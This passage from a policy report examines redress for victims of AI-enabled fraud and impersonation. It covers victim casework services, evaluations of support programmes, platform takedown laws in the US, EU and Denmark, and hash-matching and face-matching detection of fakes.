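Proving who is calling is the hardest requirement, particularly to someone whom a cloned voice has already deceived. Genuine officials sometimes contact victims without warning. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI notified 3,780 people in 2025 that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them had not known. Such a call may sound exactly like a scam. The official should ask for nothing during the call and invite the victim to hang up and call back on a number listed on the agency's website. When someone has already reported a fraud, the agency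 can provide a case number and explain in advance who will contact them and how, so that they can check later callers against those details.

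## Victim advocates and casework

Most of the remedies described so far work only if the victim starts and keeps pursuing them. A victim of identity theft may have to write to three credit bureaus, a lender, a debt collector and the tax authority, often while frightened or ashamed. A victim advocate is a trained caseworker who helps with this. Advocates do not refund losses, and they usually cannot make a company reply.

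Many victims have no advocate or caseworker. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) draws on interviews with 58 Americans who had lost money to online scams. It reports that all of them felt alone and confused afterwards, and that only one got any money back, in a settlement with her bank.

### From first contact to closure

The Identity Theft Resource Center in the United States runs a typical casework service. People can contact its advisors by phone, text, online chat, email, web form or letter. The center's *ITRC 2025 Annual Report Highlights Organization's Commitment to a World* (2026) reports 7,192 requests from 5,962 people in 2025, so most clients probably asked for help only once.

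An advisor first has to work out what happened, which the caller may not know. In the year to March 2026, 757 people asked the centre about a possible problem or about how to protect their identity, and about half were unsure whether anyone had misused their information.

The advisor then gives the client a recovery plan suited to the crime. If a thief has the client's Social Security number, the plan centres on a credit freeze and regular checks of credit reports. If a thief has broken into a phone or computer, the client needs new passwords, a second login step and a check of which devices are logged in to each account. The order of these steps can matter. A client with a hijacked email account and a fraudulent loan in her name should secure the email first, because the thief could otherwise read the lender's replies.

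Clients carry out most of the plan themselves, including the letters, disputes and phone calls. The advisor's job is to know which document each institution requires and what to try when one refuses. One client who suffers from panic and anxiety described weekly calls in which the advisor suggested a new approach after each setback.

One advisor told the Identity Theft Resource Center that some victims ask for practical steps while others want reassurance, and the study of Reddit posts found much the same. Advisors can listen and reassure, but they are not therapists, and a client with suicidal thoughts also needs clinical help.

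The centre keeps one record for each person and opens a separate case for each incident. This lets an advisor see, for example, that a new credit card application followed an email takeover, and warn clients about recovery scams if they have lost money. The centre has no formal test for closing a problem, since its surveys let clients decide whether their concern is resolved.

### Good advice, unresolved cases

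In the Identity Theft Resource Center's 2026 satisfaction survey, 90% of the 236 respondents gave their advisor four or five out of five, and 88% gave the same marks for the advisor's dedication. About 89% rated the advisor as knowledgeable, and 83% were comfortable with their plan. The respondents chose to respond and make up about 4% of the people the centre helped that year, so the figures for all clients may be lower.

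In the centre's separate financial survey, 74% of clients had taken the steps recommended in their plan, but only about 40 of the 139 people who answered the detailed questions (29%) considered their concern resolved.

A client can follow good advice and still have no success, because someone else makes the final decision. An advisor can help her write a dispute letter, for example, but only the lender can cancel the false loan. Only about 4% of clients found the steps in their plan confusing, 4% thought there were too many, and 3% found the plan hard to follow. The centre mostly blames institutions that do not respond and processes that take months.

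The surveys alone do not prove this explanation, because some cases were probably still in progress and clients were reporting on their own efforts. An Australian case gives more direct evidence. A criminal opened accounts in one person's name at two banks. One bank told the victim which documents the criminal had used and how to protect their identity, and the other did neither. The victim and the crime were the same, so the difference came from the banks.

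### IDCARE in Australia and New Zealand

That case comes from IDCARE, a charity that supports victims of identity theft and online crime in Australia and New Zealand. IDCARE's *Australian Cybercrime Victim Experiences and Needs (2024-2025)* (2025) reports more than 100,000 cases in the year to July 2025. Relative to population, that is over a hundred times as many as the US centre handles. Referrals account for much of the difference. More than 2,000 organisations send people to IDCARE, and only about one client in five arrives without a referral.

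An IDCARE case manager asks what happened and what worries the client most, assesses the risks and writes a response plan. IDCARE also has technicians who remove malicious software from clients' devices and a centre that offers psychological support. Between April and June 2025 it dealt with more than 27,000 people and had over 70,000 contacts with them.

The charity cannot keep up with demand, which rose by 21% in a year. It turns many people away and limits others to advice by email, particularly those who have received notice of a data breach but have not yet suffered serious harm.

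According to IDCARE's *Stronger Support for 100,000 Identity Crime Victims Each Year*, the Australian government has given the organisation A$15 million for three years, or about A$50 for each person or business it helps. The full cost per case is higher because IDCARE also pays for casework by selling services to companies and governments. CivicGraph, a database compiled from public registers, lists IDCARE's revenue at A$18.8 million. If all of that went on casework, each case would cost about A$190, so the true figure is probably between A$50 and A$190.

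Many organisations that refer customers to the charity IDCARE contribute nothing to its costs, so those that do pay subsidise the rest. A bank, for example, can refer a distressed customer without paying for the help she receives.

Evidence that casework reduces repeat cybercrime is promising but limited. IDCARE has welcomed a Victoria Police study which found that people IDCARE supported were significantly less likely to suffer another cybercrime. IDCARE's announcement does not give the size of the reduction, the number of people studied or how the police chose a comparison group. People who accept a caseworker's help may already be more careful than those who don't, so the support may not explain the whole difference.

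### The British unit that rings victims

In England and Wales, the National Economic Crime Victim Care Unit, run by the City of London Police, calls people who have reported fraud or cybercrime, mainly those whose cases no force will investigate. A basic call offers guidance and tells the victim where else to get help. Victims the unit considers vulnerable get fuller support, and some get a visit from their local force. According to the City of London Police, the unit provides the basic service for all 43 forces and the fuller service for 38.

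Action Fraud's *Specialist victim care unit which supports thousands of vulnerable fraud victims* reports that the unit supported 113,356 people in the year to March 2023. A separate police team helps victims whose cases City of London detectives are investigating. It was supporting 4,999 people, according to a quarterly update for 2024/25.

The best outside evidence on the unit is the Home Office's *Experiences of victims of fraud and cyber crime* (2025), though the data are old. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 753 victims who had received help from the unit when it was a pilot, and 1,697 who had reported a crime but had not received its help. The interviews took place between February and May 2019, 9 to 22 months after the victims reported the crimes.

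| Outcome in the Home Office survey | Helped by the unit | Dealt with only by the national reporting centre | Contacted by the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the help | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Felt safer because of it | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Victim of another fraud since reporting | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Victim of another cybercrime since reporting | 3% | 4% | 4% |

None of the differences in repeat crime was statistically significant. The gap between 5% and 7% is about fourteen people in groups of roughly 700, so the survey could easily have missed a modest benefit. The groups were also not randomly assigned, and they differed in where the victims lived and what crimes they had reported.

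The City of London Police figure is much lower, with repeat victims making up about 0.2% of the people the unit reaches by phone. The survey's 5% is a better guide to how often fraud recurs, because the survey asked people directly, over at least nine months, while the police figure is quarterly and probably includes only people who reported again.

People's habits differed more clearly. About 30% of those the unit helped said its advice had led them to turn on a second login step. Only 4% of the other victims said they had done so for their main email account because of advice, though 14% had done it because of the crime itself. The two questions were not identical, and the answers depend on memory. Still, a conversation plausibly changes more behaviour than a letter.

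The unit's main weakness was delay. Of the people it helped, 45% had needed immediate advice on how to stop the crime or limit the loss, but only 34% received any. One victim compared the advice to shutting the stable door after the horse had bolted. The Home Office says the unit has cut the wait to a few weeks since the survey. That may be soon enough to prevent a second fraud, but it is too late to freeze stolen money, which can leave a mule account within a day.

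Its method of choosing whom to help also missed people. Almost half of the victims who did not meet the official criteria for vulnerability said in the survey that they had felt vulnerable straight after the crime.

### Peer support, coaching and the missing trials

Victims can also help each other. The US non-profit FightCybercrime runs online support groups for people who have lost money in romance scams. Lawrence (2025), in *The Role of Online Peer Support Groups in the Recovery of Romance Fraud Victims*, reports a survey of 67 people who had taken part in a group in 2024. About 87% said the group had given them valuable resources for dealing with loneliness and the tricks scammers use. Some also wrote that sharing their experiences had helped.

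This is evidence that participants liked the groups, but not that the groups helped them recover. The published summary does not report depression, anxiety or repeat fraud before and after the groups, or compare participants with victims who did not join. Lawrence also works for the organisation that runs the groups. There appears to be no controlled trial of peer support for fraud victims.

One-to-one coaching has slightly better evidence. A programme at Wayne State University in Detroit helps older victims of scams and identity theft to report the crime, repair their credit and deal with debt collectors. *The Impact of Financial Coaching on Health and Finances* (Lichtenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2020) compared 20 people who received coaching with 20 who did not. Six months after the coaching ended, the coached group was significantly less anxious, while the uncoached group's health had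 not changed significantly. The coaches also saved or recovered money for nearly 65% of their clients, or about 13 people.

However, the groups differed from the start. The people who received coaching had more health problems, poorer memory and less social support, so they may have had more room to improve. *Successful Aging Thru Financial Empowerment (SAFE)* (Hall and Lichtenberg, 2025) summarises a later study of 115 clients, which found significantly less stress after six months. The summary mentions no comparison group, and stress often fades with time.

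*The VIP trial* (Serfaty, Satchell and colleagues, 2025), a randomised study in Britain, comes closest to a proper test of emotional support. It recruited 131 crime victims aged 65 or over who were still distressed three months after the crime. Half were offered up to ten sessions of talking therapy on top of the usual support. Three months later, the therapy had made no overall difference to depression or anxiety.

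That result is weak evidence about fraud victims, because only three participants were victims of fraud, and most of the rest had suffered burglary, theft or criminal damage. The trial fell well short of its target of 226 people, and the researchers concluded that the therapists had not delivered the treatment competently. For anyone planning a service, the trial is a warning that a sensible programme can fail if staff deliver it poorly.

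The City of London Police and the University of Cambridge are running a trial that involves only fraud victims (College of Policing, *Fraud victim crime prevention RCT*). It tests whether victims are more likely to protect themselves if police give them prevention advice in a form that suits them. The trial was due to finish in March 2026, but the college still listed it as ongoing in June. Its results should help show which kind of message works, but not whether having a caseworker helps. In *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud*, DeLiema and Kolluri (2025) conclude that there is "very little research on what works" to protect older people from fraud.

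### Is casework worth the cost?

One objection to casework is that it costs money but does not return any to victims. A government could spend the same funds on refunds or on police who freeze accounts.

The British unit's own estimate of its savings is weak evidence of its value. Action Fraud credits the unit with preventing £2.9 million of fraud among the 349,322 people it had helped by 2023. That is about £8 per person, barely enough to cover the cost of a phone call. But preventing further losses is only one of the unit's purposes, and any count of prevented losses is partly guesswork.

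Casework looks better value where victims have rights they are not using. In one British survey, about half the victims of authorised payment fraud had not tried to get a refund. The Home Office found that victims in higher social grades recovered 25% of their losses on average, compared with 9% in lower grades. Different kinds of fraud may explain part of this gap, but some of it is probably due to differences in who knows how to complain. An advocate who helps a customer make a valid claim gets money back for them, though the bank pays it.

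The people who contacted IDCARE lost about A$601 million in a year, or roughly A$6,000 per case. Even at A$190 a case, the service would cover its cost if it recovered or protected about 3% of the average loss, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Some of the benefit is not financial. One victim in the Home Office's interviews had to borrow money for food after losing £75, while another lost £40,000 and still had savings. Loss of trust in other people, damaged relationships and poor sleep best predicted who still felt affected months later, and a refund would not necessarily fix these problems.

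### The power to advise and the power to compel

How much an advocate's letter can achieve depends on what the law requires the recipient to do. If an advisor helps an American woman send her identity theft report to a credit bureau, the bureau must block the false entries within four business days. But an advisor who helps Deborah Del Mastro write to the company that wired her money to Mexico can only ask for help, because she authorised the payments herself.

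Victims' comments to IDCARE suggest that they depend heavily on institutions' goodwill where there is no such duty. Complaints outnumbered compliments for every type of institution, including banks, where 43% of the feedback was positive. Less than 2% of the comments about law enforcement mentioned officers acting to stop the misuse. The comments came from people who needed a caseworker, so they probably overstate how badly institutions treat victims in general. IDCARE wants a national victims' charter, backed by regulation, to set a minimum standard.

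Ombudsmen have powers that advocates lack. New Zealand's banking ombudsman was able to find out how much money was left in a scammer's account when the victim reported the fraud, and Australia's financial ombudsman will be able to hear claims against platforms and telecoms firms as well as banks. But an ombudsman has to be neutral and can't take the victim's side as an advocate can. The two roles work best in sequence, with the advocate preparing the case that the ombudsman decides.

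Minnesota law lets banks hold a transaction for three weeks if they believe that an older customer is a victim of fraud or financial abuse. *Financial Autonomy Versus Financial Safety* (DeLiema, 2025) reports that officials opened 638 investigations after referrals in 2024. Holds were placed in 19% of them, protecting $8 million, or about $66,000 per hold. Advice would not have protected the money of a customer who refused to believe she was being deceived. The drawback is that a bank can stop a competent adult from using her own money, and it will sometimes be wrong about the fraud. The law also does not require banks to act.

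Independence from banks also matters. IDCARE lists several large banks, including ANZ, Westpac and HSBC, as supporters on its website. That does not seem to have silenced the charity, which openly criticises how some banks treat victims. But a service that relies on voluntary contributions from banks is poorly placed to force them to pay victims.

### What an impersonated person can get

People can use any of these services without having lost money, and the US centre advises people who are only worried. About 43% of the victims in the Home Office's survey had no financial loss. IDCARE reports that the amount a client loses is unrelated to the psychological harm, which is a good reason not to ration help by the size of the loss.

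An advisor could help someone like Sarah Del Mastro, whose voice a criminal apparently copied, talk through what happened and plan what to do next. The man who rang her mother asked about panic attacks, so the advisor might start by asking how he knew about them. If he had got into Sarah's phone or email, she could lock him out. If he had guessed or read about them online, she could at least stop worrying about her accounts. The advisor could also help the family choose a code word and decide whom to warn.

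She might not fit the services' categories, though. The US centre sorts misuse into five types, and none covers a copied voice or face. The British unit works from crime reports, and its staff might regard her mother as the only victim. At IDCARE, a client with no misused account and no stolen money could receive only advice by email.

David Amron, the surgeon in the fake advertisements, is closer to the small businesses that already seek help from IDCARE. Impersonation and damaged reputation are among the ten most common problems they bring to it, often after criminals hijack a firm's social media account to deceive its customers. A caseworker could help Amron collect evidence, warn patients and report each new copy of the videos. His staff did much of this for eleven days while the videos kept returning. A caseworker would have spared them some of the work, but Meta would still have decided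 when to remove the videos.

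## Takedown of impersonating content

A platform's duty to remove a fake depends on the country and on what the fake shows. In the European Union, anyone who reports illegal content is entitled to a decision and has several ways to challenge it. In the United States, the only firm federal deadline for removing fakes applies to intimate images, so it does not cover cases like that of David Amron, whose face criminals used to sell a cream.

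### What an impersonated person can demand

| Fake | Legal basis | Form of complaint | Deadline | If the platform ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake profile, US | The platform's own rules; some state impersonation laws | Impersonation form, sometimes with proof of identity | None in federal law | Sue the impostor or go to the police |
| Cloned-voice clip, US | The platform's own rules; some state laws on voice and likeness | Privacy or impersonation form | None in federal law | Sue, usually the person who made or posted it |
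| Deepfake advertisement, US | Copyright, if it reuses the person's own footage | Copyright notice | "Expeditiously" | Sue the platform for infringement |
| Any of the three, EU | Digital Services Act, plus the law that makes the content illegal | Notice of illegal content | No fixed number of hours | Complain to a dispute body or regulator, or sue |
| Intimate fake, US | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Signed removal request | 48 hours | Report the platform to the FTC |

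Suppose a criminal sets up a profile with a nurse's name and photograph and asks her friends for loans. In the US, she can submit the platform's impersonation form, but no federal statute requires the platform to act on it. Some states punish online impersonation, but those laws target the impostor, who may be anonymous and abroad.

A cloned voice clip is even harder to take down, because copyright protects a particular recording, not the sound of someone's voice, and a clone is a new recording. Tennessee has protected people's voices by statute since July 2024, but most states have no equally specific law.

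Amron has a better tool, because the makers of the cream advertisement took real footage from his YouTube channel. If he owns the copyright, he can send the platform a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The platform must then remove the video promptly or lose its protection against a copyright lawsuit. If the advertiser sends a counter-notice, the platform must restore the video unless Amron sues. But a counter-notice requires a name, an address and consent to a US court's jurisdiction, which few criminals would supply honestly. Amron's claim depends on owning the footage, not on appearing in it, so his colleague Karen Herbst, whose face and voice the makers generated with AI, would have no such claim unless they had also copied a recording or photograph that belonged to her.

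In the EU, one procedure covers all three fakes. The person sends a notice with the exact web address, her contact details, a statement of good faith and an explanation of why the content is illegal. The platform must decide promptly and objectively and tell her the outcome. If it refuses, she can use its internal appeal, take the case to a certified dispute body whose rulings do not bind the platform, complain to her national regulator, or go to court. Regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

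These rights depend on platforms providing a usable reporting form. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content broke the rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's paid blue tick misled people about who was behind an account.

Some governments set short deadlines for acting on impersonation complaints. India's rules gave online platforms 24 hours, including for complaints about morphed images, and an amendment in February 2026 cut this to two hours.

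### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is the closest US law comes to a general removal right. When Senator Ted Cruz first tried to pass it, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’* described a bill that would make it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and require social media companies to run a removal process. The removal requirement took effect on 19 May 2026.

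A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on a covered site sends a request with four parts, which Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* sets out on its own complaint page:

1. Her signature, which can be electronic, or that of an authorised representative.
2. Enough information to find the content, such as its web address.
3. A brief statement, made in good faith, that she did not consent to its publication.
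4. Her contact details.

If the platform receives a valid request at 9 a.m. on Monday, it must remove the image by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. If it does neither, she can report it at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), which reprints the agency's consumer advice. The FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The woman cannot sue the platform under the Act, so her remedy depends on the agency pursuing her case or others like it.

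The FTC seems to have enforced the law lightly so far. By 20 May, the day after the duty began, it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. It has since concentrated on telling the public about the law, and its *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) announces a December event for librarians. The agency does not appear to have publicly penalized any platform for missing the 48-hour deadline. Platforms may be complying, or the agency may not have finished any cases, but nobody outside the FTC can tell which without a published count of complaints.

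The Act leaves out most of the harms that AI fraud causes to impersonated people. It does not cover Amron's advertisement because the advertisement showed him clothed. It does not cover voice clips because it applies only to visual depictions. A fabricated video of a financial expert or a fake profile that uses an ordinary holiday photograph does not qualify either. The removal duty also excludes email services. The Act overlaps with fraud mainly in sexual blackmail, in which a criminal threatens to publish a fake nude unless the victim pays. It makes such threats a crime and gives the victim a quick way to get the image removed if the criminal publishes it.

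FTC rules against impersonation give Amron no right to have the video removed. They let the agency pursue people who pose as a government body or a business, or who falsely claim a business's endorsement, which might describe the people who used his name. In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to update the rules, or take other action, to address advertising systems that may help impersonation scams spread.

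### Wrongful removal and false complaints

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal process before it became law. Platforms risk a penalty for leaving up an illegal image but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Because they have only 48 hours to decide, their safest policy is to remove whatever people complain about. The Act does not require a platform to hear from the person who posted the image, and it sets no specific penalty for a false request. Critics also feared that powerful people would use the Act against unflattering material. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

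The best defence of the Act's approach to intimate images is that the category is narrow and easy to recognise. A moderator can usually see whether a picture is sexual. The public rarely loses much if a platform wrongly removes one, but leaving up a harmful one can do serious damage within hours. The trade seems reasonable, although it does not explain why the Act gives the person who posted the image no way to appeal.

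The reply is weaker for faces and voices in general, because they appear in news reports, satire and criticism. An impostor could also use the process against a victim. If Amron posted a warning to patients that included a clip of the fake advertisement, the criminals could report his warning as the impersonation. An automatic system might remove the warning even without a complaint, since it would contain the same images as the fake.

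EU law and US copyright law offer partial safeguards against wrongful takedowns. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must explain a removal to the person who posted the content, let them appeal, and temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. US copyright law makes people who knowingly send false takedown notices liable for damages, but the people they harm rarely win in court.

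Paid advertisements justify a stricter approach than ordinary posts. A platform can pause an advertisement as soon as the person in it complains and ask the advertiser for proof of consent. If the complaint is false, the advertiser loses a few days and the platform can extend the campaign. A satirist whose video is removed on the eve of an election cannot recover the lost audience so easily. This rule would have addressed Amron's case without restricting ordinary posts.

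### Laws that give people rights over their likeness

Denmark is trying to make deepfakes easier to report under the EU procedure. According to EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, someone reporting a deepfake must give a precise and well-supported explanation of why it is illegal. That is simple if the video promotes a fraudulent investment, but difficult if it only shows a real person saying things they never said. Under a law that bans sharing realistic imitations without consent, the complainant only has to explain that she is the person shown and did not agree.

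The plan began with a cross-party agreement, published by the Danish culture ministry (Kulturministeriet), to add the protection to copyright law. The protection covers everyone, with extra rules for performers whose work someone imitates. The draft extended it to foreign nationals, so Amron might be able to use it against a video shown in Denmark. EPRS reports that the protection would last for 50 years after a person's death.

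*Denmark political parties agree to protect Danes against deepfakes* explains that under Denmark's planned rules, Danish and EU authorities could fine a platform that fails to remove an imitation, but people who share one would not face fines or prison. It also notes that the plan creates no special right to compensation, so an impersonated person seeking damages would have to rely on ordinary civil law.

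Two objections came before the Danish parliament as written questions to the minister. One, in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del, Spørgsmål 26*, draws on the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who thinks copyright is the wrong framework. Copyright traditionally helps people share creative work by licensing it for payment, while this law is meant to stop sharing. The label matters little to a fraud victim as long as the platform removes the fake. It matters more to actors and singers, because they may come under pressure to sign away a right that can be licensed.

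The think tank Justitia raised a more practical objection, about satire. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), the bill allows satire, parody and social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. Justitia points out, in a response cited in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del, Spørgsmål 29*, that Danish law has no clear definition of misinformation. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, accepts that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts. Someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she found it deeply intrusive even if it bore a satire label, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

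Platforms have to decide whether content is parody or impersonation long before a judge does, although it is sensible to leave hard cases to judges. Most fraudulent advertisements are not hard cases, since an advertisement that impersonates a surgeon to sell a cream is not parody.

The proposed US NO FAKES Act would go further. According to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, it would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and visual likeness, and people or companies that make or distribute an unauthorised replica would be liable. Its Senate sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, presents it partly as a measure against scammers in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Suing a scammer is rarely practical, so the bill's pressure on platforms would matter more to victims. Platforms could face penalties of up to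 $750,000, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), which also reports concerns about free speech.

| | Denmark's bill | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice | Digital replicas of anyone's voice or visual likeness |
| Who enforces it | Regulators, after a complaint to the platform | The person, by suing |
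| Money for the impersonated person | Only through ordinary civil law | Damages |
| Latest step | Introduced on 8 October 2026 | Committee approval on 18 June 2026; blocked on the Senate floor on 30 September |
| Status in early December 2026 | Apparently still before parliament | Apparently still awaiting passage |

Both have moved slowly. Denmark sent its draft to the European Commission, which commented on 3 February 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The draft was due to take effect in July 2026, but Stampe now hopes for the new year. Parliament still had to approve it, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

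Representative María Elvira Salazar's office announced a House companion to the NO FAKES Act in May 2026, in *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act*. The Senate committee backed the bill unanimously a month later. Cruz then blocked it as part of a long dispute with Blackburn about AI regulation, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Senator Cory Booker had once blocked Cruz's own TAKE IT DOWN bill by objecting to passing it without a full vote, but it later became law. One senator's objection therefore doesn't necessarily kill a bill, but Congress has little time left before its term ends in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse.

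Neither proposal would do much for Sarah Del Mastro. The Danish bill concerns sharing, and a call to one person's mother probably doesn't count as sharing under it. The NO FAKES Act might let her sue the caller if the police found him.

### How StopNCII recognises a copy

A removal right works on one item at a time unless the platform can recognise the same content when someone uploads it again. The best-known system for this is StopNCII, a free service for adults that the British charity SWGfL launched with Meta in 2021. It covers intimate images, including synthetic ones, and uses hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of a known file with new uploads.

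1. The person selects the image on her own phone or computer. The image never leaves the device.
2. Software on the device shrinks the image to a small grey version and records its broad pattern of light and dark as a string of 256 ones and zeros, called a hash. Nobody can rebuild the picture from this string.
3. StopNCII stores the hash and gives her a case number, which she can use to check or withdraw the case.
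4. Participating platforms receive the hash and compare it with the hashes of images on their services.
5. If a hash is close enough, the platform checks the image against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them.

The system measures how close two hashes are by counting the positions at which they differ. A common limit for this type of hash is 31 out of 256. Saving a photograph at lower quality, resizing it or adding a small watermark barely changes the pattern of light and dark, so the copy might differ in ten positions and the system would catch it. Two unrelated images differ in about 128 positions on average, as two sets of 256 coin tosses would, so false matches are rare. A heavy crop or a rotation can push a copy over the limit.

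Hash matching misses new fakes because of the same arithmetic. If a criminal asks an image generator for another picture of the same woman in a different pose and room, the light and dark areas fall in different places. A hash identifies a picture without recording who is in it, so the two hashes may differ in about as many positions as those of photographs of two different people.

StopNCII also covers only platforms that have joined, and it does not accept ordinary fakes such as Amron's advertisement. A platform could still use the same method on its own by adding an advertisement to a blocklist after the first valid complaint. This would stop criminals from uploading the same file from a new account, which takes almost no effort today, but not from generating the video again with a new background and script. The versions that kept returning during Amron's eleven days may have been copies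 of the same file or newly generated videos.

### Matching a face instead of a file

Likeness detection searches content for a particular person's face. A computer turns a reference picture of the face into a list of numbers that stays similar across photographs of the same person, then looks for faces with similar numbers. It can therefore find a fake that nobody has seen before.

YouTube began offering likeness detection to creators in its partner programme in October 2025. A creator submits a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube then lists videos in which that face seems to appear, and the creator can request removal, make a copyright claim or leave the video up. At launch the system searched for faces but not voices. YouTube does not promise to remove every video a creator reports, because it allows for parody and similar uses.

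Meta uses face matching to detect scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' images. When its systems flag a possible scam advertisement showing a public figure, they compare the face with the person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advertisement. The company says it deletes the facial data after the comparison. Public figures in the EU and Britain have to opt in.

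| | Hash matching | Likeness detection |
|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | A hash of each known image | A reference picture or video of their face |
| Finds an exact copy | Yes | Yes, if the face is visible |
| Finds a newly generated fake | No | Often |
| Finds a cloned voice | Not with an image hash | Not with a face scan |
| Main source of error | Heavily edited copies | Lookalikes and genuine videos |

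Likeness detection can find a person's face in a video but cannot by itself show that the video is fake. A surgeon who lectures often would receive alerts about his own lectures and about lookalikes. Suppose a platform checks a million new videos a day against his face and wrongly flags one in 100,000. He would get ten false alerts a day, so if the platform also caught five fakes, two-thirds of his alerts would be wrong, even without counting those about his own lectures. Meta reduces this problem by checking only advertisements that already look suspicious, but it then misses fakes that do not.

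The reference scan also creates a risk, because someone whose face criminals have already misused must trust a platform with a precise record of it and cannot change their face if the record leaks. The scan suits public figures better than private people. A nurse might reasonably refuse to enrol with five companies to guard against a fake profile that may never appear, although she could enrol once one does.

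### How quickly do fakes come down?

The clearest independent test is in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), by Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues. Before the TAKE IT DOWN removal duty began, they posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images in the copyright group within 25 hours but none in the nudity group in more than three weeks.

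Fifty images on one platform are too few to establish a general removal rate, but the difference between 25 removals and none is far too large to be chance. Because the images were of the same kind, the type of complaint made the difference. Platforms take a legal risk when they ignore copyright notices, and in 2024 they took much less risk by ignoring complaints about intimate images. Repeating the test now would show whether the 48-hour duty has closed the gap. The result also suggests that an impersonated person who owns any of the footage in a fake should try a copyright notice as well as the impersonation form.

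In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that give evidence on refused complaints. In them, safety staff estimated that in 2023 users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The documents also showed that Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Meta said the documents gave a selective view. The estimate is old and covers scam messages, not complaints by impersonated people, but the staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

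Companies' own published figures are more flattering. Meta said that user reports of advertisements misusing celebrities fell by 22% worldwide in the first half of 2025, after it introduced face matching. Fewer such advertisements may have been running, but reports would also fall if the fakes became more convincing or if users gave up reporting them. Meta has not released the data needed to distinguish between these explanations.

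The Revenge Porn Helpline, which SWGfL also runs, says that more than 90% of the intimate images it reports are removed. That figure is self-reported, though not by a platform. The helpline's trained staff know which form to use and whom to follow up with, so a person reporting alone will probably have less success.

The largest gap in the evidence is how often impersonating content reappears after removal. Nobody seems to have measured this, and Amron's testimony that new versions kept appearing for eleven days is one of the few detailed accounts. Removal rates can miss the problem completely. If a platform removes each advertisement within 48 hours and the criminals replace it at once, the platform can truthfully report that it met every deadline, even though patients could see the fake every day. Counting the people who saw any version after the first complaint would reveal the problem,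 and platforms already have the viewing data to do this.

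## A redress design for synthetic-media harms

Surveys and testimony suggest that victims need seven things afterwards, and each of the seven redress models supplies only some of them. In this table, "yes" means a law or service meets the need for most of the people it covers. "Partly" means it works only in some cases or depends on somebody's goodwill.

| Model | Speed | Money | Corrected records | One place to report | Removal of fakes | Emotional support | Protection from repeat fraud |
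|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit freezes and record repair | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Britain's mandatory refunds | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| US refund claims | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Liability shared with telecoms firms and platforms | Untested | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Emergency freezing of money | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
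| Victim advocates | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Takedown | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |

No model fully meets more than three of the needs, and none reliably removes fakes. Emotional support comes only from advocates, whom most victims never meet. The models also are not linked, so an American who pays after a cloned-voice call has to approach her bank, the FBI and perhaps a platform separately, when she is least able to organise anything.

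The gap is widest for impersonated people. Every model except advocacy starts from a payment, a credit file or a piece of online content. Sarah Del Mastro, whose voice a criminal apparently copied to extort money from her mother Deborah, had none of these to complain about.

A design that closes these gaps needs five parts. Some are supported by evidence, while others use a measure that works against a different kind of theft.

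| Part | Evidence or analogy? | Who pays | Likely abuse | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report that starts a recall, account locks and content removal | Some evidence that speed saves money; joining the three is an analogy with fraud alerts | Government runs it; firms pay to connect | Freezing an honest seller's money | Short holds that lapse without further grounds |
| Incident certificate | Analogy with the identity theft report | Government issues it; recipients pay to comply | Escaping real debts, silencing critics | Criminal penalties, reasoned refusals and appeals |
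| Refunds for deception, with or without AI | British evidence for domestic transfers; no evidence for the extensions | Payment firms, which can reclaim from others at fault | Invented scams | Firms check the receiving account's records |
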